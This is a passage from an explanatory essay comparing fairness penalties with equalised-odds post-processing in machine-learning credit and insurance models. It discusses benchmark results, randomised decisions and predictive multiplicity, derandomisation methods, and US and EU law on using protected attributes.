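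Suppose a penalised neural network has 80% accuracy and a violation of 0.05. An unpenalised logistic regression has 81% accuracy and a violation of 0.20, and post-processing reduces these to 78% and 0.05. The penalty seems two points better than post-processing. But if unprocessing the network raises its accuracy to 84%, its scores were already better than the logistic regression's. The two-point lead may then come from the choice of a neural network rather than the penalty. A fair test would post-process the network's own scores.

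Such a test inherently favours post-processing. A penalised model normally applies one threshold to everyone, and post-processing can always keep that threshold for every group. Post-processing a model's scores to the level of violation the model already has therefore cannot reduce its accuracy on the data used to choose the thresholds. The more important question is whether one model, chosen only for its accuracy, can replace all the models that developers train for particular levels of fairness.

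### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt tested this on five prediction tasks from recent US census surveys, each covering 0.6 to 2.3 million people, and on a smaller medical survey. They combined four kinds of model (gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression) with five fairness methods. Two of the methods, learned fair representations and a correlation remover, change the data before training. The other three, which act during training, are two versions of the reductions method and FairGBM, a version of gradient boosting with fairness constraints. None of the five penalises maximal correlation.

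Counting the four models without a fairness method, this gave 20 combinations. For each dataset they proceeded as follows:

1. Train each combination 50 times with randomly chosen settings, which gives 1,000 models.
2. Unprocess all 1,000 models on validation data and select the one with the highest accuracy.
3. Post-process that single model for every allowed violation r, in steps of 0.01.
4. Compare the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models on test data.

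In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, Cruz and Hardt ran the five census tasks twice, once with four racial groups and once with two, and the medical survey once, for a total of 11,000 models. In every case, the curve from the single most accurate model matched or beat all the others, within 95% confidence intervals. The comparison favoured the other methods, since any of the 1,000 models could have beaten the curve by luck on the test data.

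On the census tasks, the most accurate model always used gradient boosting, but its training sometimes included a fairness method. With four racial groups, it was an ordinary gradient boosting model on two of the five tasks, included the correlation remover on two others, and came from the reductions method on the fifth. The study therefore shows that developers can leave the final level of fairness to post-processing, but fairness methods may still be useful in training, since they produced the most accurate scores on three tasks. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the much longer training time of some fairness methods may explain those scores.

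The result is less informative when the groups differ little to begin with. On ACSIncome, the most accurate model had a violation of 0.38 with four groups but only 0.16 with two. On two other tasks with two groups, the violation was below 0.01 before post-processing, so a fairness method had almost nothing to correct.

The medical survey, which contains 49,075 people, about as many as Adult, is the hardest test for post-processing because scores from a smaller dataset are likely to be further from the true probabilities. Post-processing still matched or beat the alternatives, but the confidence intervals were wide. Cruz and Hardt acknowledge that post-processing may fail on other data and ask for more research on when it does. They did not test images or text.

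Post-processing was also quick. Once a model's scores were available, solving the linear programme usually took a few seconds, whereas the reductions method took between ten and a hundred times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting. Training a single model with a Rényi penalty is much faster than using the reductions method. But each value of λ requires a newly trained model, so a curve with 20 points requires 20 models, whereas post-processing can produce the whole curve from one.

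### Later benchmarks

More recent comparisons have not settled the matter. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compares fairness methods on synthetic data generated under differential privacy. It finds that two of the three post-processing methods it tests, equalised-odds post-processing and reject option classification, are the most reliable. Reject option classification decides in favour of the disadvantaged group and against the advantaged one for applicants closest to the threshold. The third method, which also tries to keep scores calibrated, gave variable results.

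Reject option classification did less well in *Learning Fair Classifiers via Min-Max F-divergence Regularization* (2023), where training penalties built on f-divergences, including chi-squared, consistently gave better results under both fairness conditions tested. The two studies used different data and different sets of penalties, so they do not directly contradict each other. But they show that a ranking of one post-processing method against one set of penalties may not hold elsewhere.

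Combining the two approaches seems to add little. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* trains a model with a fairness method until the violation falls below a chosen level, such as 0.10 or 0.05 for demographic parity, and then post-processes it. On ACSIncome and on ENEM, a dataset of Brazilian exam results, the combination occasionally did slightly better than either method alone, but its results generally fell between the two. This would be expected if both methods are already close to the same optimal curve. These results give little support to Woodworth and colleagues' recommendation to combine the methods, at least on data like these.

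### Why the studies disagree

The direct comparisons differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Model | Fairness condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baharlouei and colleagues | Logistic regression | Equal opportunity | Rényi penalty more accurate |
| Lowy and colleagues | Logistic regression | All three | FERMI more accurate |
| Tang and Zhang | Logistic regression | Equalised odds | Post-processing had the lowest violation, but not the lowest error |
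| Cruz and Hardt | Four kinds, with gradient boosting best | Equalised odds | Post-processing equal or better, but no Rényi penalty tested |

The type of model is probably the most important difference between the experiments. Baharlouei and colleagues point out that they used logistic regression for both the penalty and post-processing, so a better model cannot explain their result. But logistic regression may itself favour the penalty, because post-processing depends on accurate scores and logistic regression's scores are often further from the true probabilities than those of gradient boosting. In Cruz and Hardt's two main plots, no logistic regression was accurate enough to appear among the best models. It's quite possible that a penalised logistic regression beats a post-processed logistic regression but loses to post-processed gradient boosting, in which case both findings are correct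 for the models tested.

The level of fairness may also explain part of the disagreement. Neither of the two papers that favour the penalties describes a relaxed version of post-processing. If they used the exact version, the penalties had the advantage of tolerating some violation. Comparing whole accuracy-fairness curves avoids this problem. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* compares them using two areas. One is larger when a method achieves good combinations of accuracy and fairness, and the other is larger when some of its settings produce poor ones, as happens when a method does well at only a few values of λ.

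Access to the protected attribute, by contrast, gives post-processing an advantage in Cruz and Hardt's study, because group thresholds depend on it. A lender may be unable to use that advantage in practice. Xian and Zhao's version, which estimates the group from the applicant's other features, would be a fairer comparison for a penalised model without access to the group, but none of the four studies in the table tested it.

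Finally, researchers tend to get better results from their own methods. Baharlouei and Lowy tested penalties they had helped to invent, and Hardt co-invented the post-processing method. But Cruz and Hardt took more care over the alternatives, trying 50 random settings for each combination, and FairGBM, which Cruz had co-developed, was among the methods that failed to beat post-processing. Lowy and colleagues describe the range of λ and step sizes for FERMI in detail, but say little about how they set up post-processing. Tang and Zhang had invented neither the Rényi penalty nor the post-processing method, and they found no overall winner.

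The missing experiment is fairly simple. Someone would need to train a gradient boosting model or a neural network with a Rényi penalty on the newer census data, unprocess the model, and compare it at each level of fairness violation with the post-processed version of the most accurate model. Lee and colleagues' main experiments with maximal correlation include pre-processing and adversarial training but no post-processing, so they do not fill this gap. If the post-processed model did better again, the penalty would be worth its extra training mainly where decisions cannot depend on the applicant's group.

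## Random decisions, use of the protected attribute, and the law

A trade-off curve shows how many decisions are wrong and how far the groups' rates differ. Penalised models and randomised post-processing differ in whether two people with the same file get the same answer and whether the lender has to look up anyone's race to decide, neither of which the curve shows. Either difference can matter more to an applicant or a court than a percentage point of accuracy.

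### Objections to the lottery

Hardt and colleagues' rule for scores gives everyone between a group's two thresholds the same fixed chance of a loan. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024) examine this rule on American credit scores from 2003 in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*. The rule gave a white applicant who scored 25 and one who scored 49.5 the same 50% chance of a loan, although the first was 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant who scored 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one who scored 25.

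The chance of approval also depended on race. Some black applicants had a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant could get at any score, and no black applicant could get a 50% chance. Small and colleagues propose a condition called equalised individual odds, which requires any chance of approval that exists in one group to exist at some score in every other group.

Neither objection is a reason to prefer deterministic models. A penalised model with one threshold treats near-identical applicants more differently than the lottery does, because the chance of approval jumps from 0 to 100% at the threshold rather than from 0 to 50%. Deterministic thresholds also satisfy equalised individual odds automatically, because the only chances of approval in any group are 0 and 100%.

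Small and colleagues keep the lottery but make the chance of a loan rise with the score. Suppose a group's thresholds are 0.4 and 0.6 and the fixed chance between them is 25%. In their simplest version, the chance rises in a straight line from 0 at a score of 0.4 to 25% at 0.55, then more steeply to 100% at 0.6. The average over the range is still 25%, but more of the loans go to people who will repay. This changes the group's error rates, so the lender has to search again for thresholds that satisfy equalised odds.

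On the credit data, the new curves changed accuracy by at most 0.016 percentage points in any group and kept the violation of equalised odds below 0.0002. Depending on the curve, the applicant who scored 49.5 became 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one who scored 25. But Hispanic applicants, whose ROC curve was the lowest at the chosen point, faced a single threshold, so their chance of a loan was always 0 or 100%. The solution for all four racial groups therefore does not meet Small and colleagues' own condition.

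Randomised decisions also give rejected applicants a reason to try again. Tang and Zhang describe a client between the two thresholds who asks the bank to rerun the model until it approves the loan. With a 50% chance of approval on each run, the client has a 97% chance of at least one approval in five runs. In the earlier example, the lender applied a strict threshold to half of group A and a lenient one to the other half. If rejected applicants kept reapplying, the lenient threshold would in effect apply to all of A. A's false and true positive rates would rise to 0.5 and 0.90 while B's stayed at 0.3 and 0.8, so equalised odds would no longer hold. Tang and Zhang see a deeper problem in equalised odds itself, which covers only groups, and they recommend finer notions of fairness where the stakes for individuals are high.

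### The case for drawing lots

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that fairness sometimes requires chance. They start from the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, a good that someone is owed for reasons of fairness. Suppose there is one kidney and two patients, whose chances of survival with it are 0.51 and 0.49. Always giving it to the first patient leaves the second with nothing, although their claims are almost equal. A weighted lottery gives the patient with the stronger claim a better chance of getting the kidney while still giving the other patient some chance. In the simplest version, a person's chance in each draw is the strength of their claim divided by the total strength of all claims still in the draw.

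Brad Hooker, another philosopher, objected that a lottery would be very unfair if a much weaker claim won. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest randomising only near the cut-off. With 100 places, for example, the 50 strongest candidates get one each, and the next 100 enter a weighted draw for the other 50. They tried this on Swiss data about job-search support, using predictions of who would still be unemployed after a year. Choosing the people in the top quarter of predictions was right 63.3% of the time, and the partial lottery lowered this by only 0.8 percentage points.

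They also propose drawing lots where models disagree. They retrained each model 11 times on random halves of the data, gave places to people whom all 11 versions ranked in the top quarter, and filled the remaining places by a lottery in which each person's chance depended on how many versions had selected them. With random forests, this randomised 32% of places and lowered the success rate by 0.2 points, while randomising the same share near the cut-off lowered it by 0.6 points.

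Lotteries help most when many organisations use the same model. Jain and colleagues cite a figure that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same hiring vendor, so a candidate whom its software underrates may be rejected by all of them. If five employers each gave that candidate an independent 20% chance, the candidate would have a 67% chance of at least one acceptance. A persistent applicant can defeat a bank's lottery in the same way, by applying repeatedly, but in hiring the repeated draws are intended.

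The argument only partly supports the lotteries in equalised-odds post-processing. Broome's account requires chances to reflect differences between claims, but the chance within the random band is fixed. The lender also draws lots to lower its accuracy in one group to the level of another. Ordinary loans are not scarce in the way that kidneys are, because a bank can usually lend to everyone it expects to repay. Jain and colleagues also reject lotteries in criminal justice, because a defendant is entitled to a judgment on their own case and is not competing with other defendants. This rules out randomised decisions in the setting of the COMPAS data, on which researchers often test them.

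### Arbitrary decisions without a lottery

Even a deterministic classifier might have given an applicant a different answer if it had been trained from another random seed. Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity when several models are about equally accurate but disagree about individuals. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, found that fairness methods can make this disagreement worse. They trained random forests with different seeds to predict students' performance, and the forests mostly agreed. After they applied a fairness method to each forest, the predictions for about half of the students were still consistent, but those for 20% were comparable to a coin toss. Accuracy and group fairness barely varied between seeds, so a trade-off curve would not reveal the disagreement.

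In their simplest example, a classifier with one feature has a single most accurate threshold, where the gaps in true and false positive rates average 0.15. If a fairness condition limits that average to 0.10, two other thresholds tie as the most accurate ones allowed. The developer's choice between them decides the outcome for applicants near the boundary.

In the worst case, ten models that each have a 10% error rate can be perfectly fair by one group measure and still give every person conflicting predictions. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that, in practice, similarly accurate models of reoffending agreed substantially more than the theoretical minimum. It recommends giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the models assigns. A lender could similarly approve anyone whom at least one good model approves, but more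 borrowers would default.

Developers can instead make the models agree. Long and colleagues average the scores of many models and prove that two such averages become exponentially less likely to disagree as the number of models grows. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) tests the Reconcile algorithm, which revises competing models until their predictions are almost identical.

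The methods Long and colleagues studied included the reductions method and Hardt and colleagues' post-processing. A neural network trained with a Rényi penalty may well have the same problem, because it also depends on its seed and the neural estimate of maximal correlation adds another source of variation. A model's measured fairness can also depend on the seed. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites work by Ganesh and colleagues that found substantial variation in group fairness between training runs.

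Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, asked members of the public what should happen when two equally good models disagree about someone. The six options included a random choice, a more complex model and a human expert. Respondents preferred the expert and liked the random choice least, but they were also strongly against using just one of the models. The question was not about equalised odds, so the answers are only indirect evidence of attitudes to lotteries. The results also don't support a lender that trains one penalised model and ignores the alternatives.

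### Removing the chance

A lender that randomises decisions can fix each person's random draw so that reapplying doesn't give them another chance. It could calculate a number between 0 and 1 from a secret key and a permanent identifier, such as a tax number, and approve the applicant if the number is below their chance of approval. The expected approval rates stay the same, and a second application with the same file gets the same answer. Two people with identical files can still get different answers, though, and someone with a high number keeps it until the lender changes the key. If several lenders shared a key, the same people would be at a disadvantage with all of them.

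Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, instead calculate the number from the applicant's file with a hash function, whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. Identical files get identical decisions, and the group rates stay close to those of the lottery if no file is common. Cotter and colleagues prove that common files are a real obstacle to matching those rates. In the earlier example of eight applicants, a deterministic rule must approve all or none of group A, so it misses the intended approval rate of 50% by 50 percentage points.

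The usual alternative to hashing is thresholding, which approves everyone whose chance of approval exceeds one half. If every applicant has a 51% chance, thresholding approves them all. Cotter and colleagues compared the two on six datasets, using randomised linear classifiers trained to have similar ROC curves for a protected group and the whole population. Thresholding did poorly on three datasets. On test data about law students, it changed the fairness measure by 0.11, compared with 0.03 for hashing.

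Hashing does not stop a determined applicant, because any change to the file produces a new draw. Cotter and colleagues give the example of a spammer who alters the spaces in a message until it gets past the filter. A loan applicant could do the same by changing the stated income by one dollar.

Hashing is also unfair to people who are similar but not identical. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, prove that this unfairness can be almost as large as possible. Two applicants with nearly identical files, each with about a 50% chance of approval, get different decisions about half the time. Wu and colleagues' first alternative is to draw one random number r for everybody and approve all applicants whose chance is at least r. If two applicants have chances of 50% and 52%, they get different decisions only when r falls between those figures, which happens 2% of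 the time.

However, if the lender uses a single draw for everyone, it can lose the group fairness that the lottery was meant to provide. In the example with strict and lenient thresholds, everyone in A who scores between the two has a 50% chance of approval. If r is 0.5 or less, the lender approves them all, and otherwise it refuses them all. In both cases, the false positive rates of A and B differ by 0.20 and their true positive rates differ by 0.10. Equalised odds holds only on average over the possible values of r.

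Wu and colleagues' compromise uses a locality-sensitive hash, which tends to put similar files in the same bucket, and gives each bucket its own number. Let d be the distance between two files, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose their original chances of approval always differ by at most αd + β. The probability that the two applicants get different decisions is then at most (α + ½)d + β + ε, where ε is a small error that the lender can choose. Group rates also stay close to their targets with high probability. The lender has to decide what makes two applicants similar, and the method works only for measures of distance that have such a hash.

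### Who needs to know the applicant's group

A Rényi penalty needs the protected attribute S only during training. Tang and Zhang used S only to calculate the penalty for some of their regression models on the Communities and Crime dataset. Standard post-processing requires S for each new applicant. Hardt and colleagues' method has this requirement, and Xian and Zhao name several later methods that share it.

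With group thresholds, two people with identical files can get different decisions because one is a man and the other a woman. A deterministic model that doesn't receive S would give both the same decision. Group thresholds also fail when applicants decline to state their group, and give applicants a reason to misstate it.

### The position in the United States

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact. A separate threshold for each race looks like disparate treatment, even when its purpose is to reduce disparate impact. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has explicitly prohibited employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes in employment-related tests, or otherwise adjusting the results by group.

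In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination by race, sex, marital status and other characteristics. Regulation B, which implements the Act, also generally prohibits lenders from asking about an applicant's race or sex, with exceptions such as mortgages, where lenders collect the information for monitoring. Many lenders therefore don't know which groups their applicants belong to. They could not apply group thresholds even if these were legal, and they would find it hard to train with a penalty because they would have to estimate the groups of past applicants.

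A penalty is easier to defend, but its legality is not settled, because the developer still uses race to choose the model's weights. The closest guidance may be *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled that a city could not discard the results of a promotion exam because of their racial pattern without strong evidence that using them would have made it liable for disparate impact. The Court added that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to everyone. Although the case did not concern machine learning, training with a penalty resembles designing the test, while changing decisions by group resembles altering the results. Xian and Zhao's version of post-processing, which estimates the applicant's group, may also be hard to defend, because the lender would still adjust decisions according to a person's probable race.

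The credit law also requires lenders to give reasons for refusals. Meyer and colleagues cite Black and colleagues' argument that a bank may struggle to justify a refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. A random refusal would be even harder to explain, because nothing in the applicant's file distinguishes them from someone who was randomly approved.

In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate-impact liability from Regulation B. The law on credit in late 2026 depends on what happened to that proposal. An executive order cannot repeal the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII, because they are statutory. Weaker disparate-impact rules would give lenders less reason to use either method, but would not make group thresholds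 lawful.

### The position in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing special categories of data, including racial or ethnic origin, with limited exceptions. Sex and age are not special categories, so a developer who penalises dependence on sex needs only an ordinary legal basis for using the data.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems, which include credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. The provider may process sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary and other data would be inadequate, and must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. A penalty fits these conditions well because it needs the data only during training, whereas a rule that needs every new applicant's ethnicity for as long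 as the lender uses the rule fits them poorly.

A firm that is allowed to process the protected attribute may still be barred from treating people differently because of it. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums. Insurers therefore cannot make their prices fairer by using separate formulas for men and women, but they can train a single formula with a penalty and leave sex out of its inputs.

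In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the bias-correction exception beyond high-risk systems and delaying the rules for high-risk systems, so a developer needs to check the text now in force.

### Evidence from use

Organisations do use lotteries for important decisions. Jain and colleagues cite admissions to public schools and medical schools, and the allocation of COVID-19 treatments. Those lotteries were a deliberate way to share out limited places or doses, unlike a random step inside a credit model.

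Cotter and colleagues, who worked at Google, included proprietary data from a large internet company in their tests. The classifier judged whether two descriptions referred to the same business, and the protected group was businesses outside chains. Hashing reproduced the randomised classifier more closely than thresholding did. However, an error about a business listing raises few of the problems that a refused loan does.

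The clearest link between Rényi penalties and industry is that Grari's co-author Marcin Detyniecki worked at the insurer AXA, though this isn't evidence that AXA uses them to set prices. In their 2020 paper on unbiased representations, Grari and colleagues give insurance pricing as a reason for the research, but their first experiment uses artificial data. In that experiment, the penalty reduced the estimated maximal correlation between the prediction and the protected attribute from 0.30 to 0.04, and accuracy fell from 79% to 68%.

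None of this work shows that a lender or insurer uses either method on real applicants. Companies rarely publish how their scoring models work, so a lack of public reports doesn't mean that none do. It is also unclear how much a model's arbitrariness affects applicants when people make the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that there has been little evidence on this question. Its field experiment in selective college admissions tests this by randomly choosing which of two equally accurate models' scores each reviewer sees.
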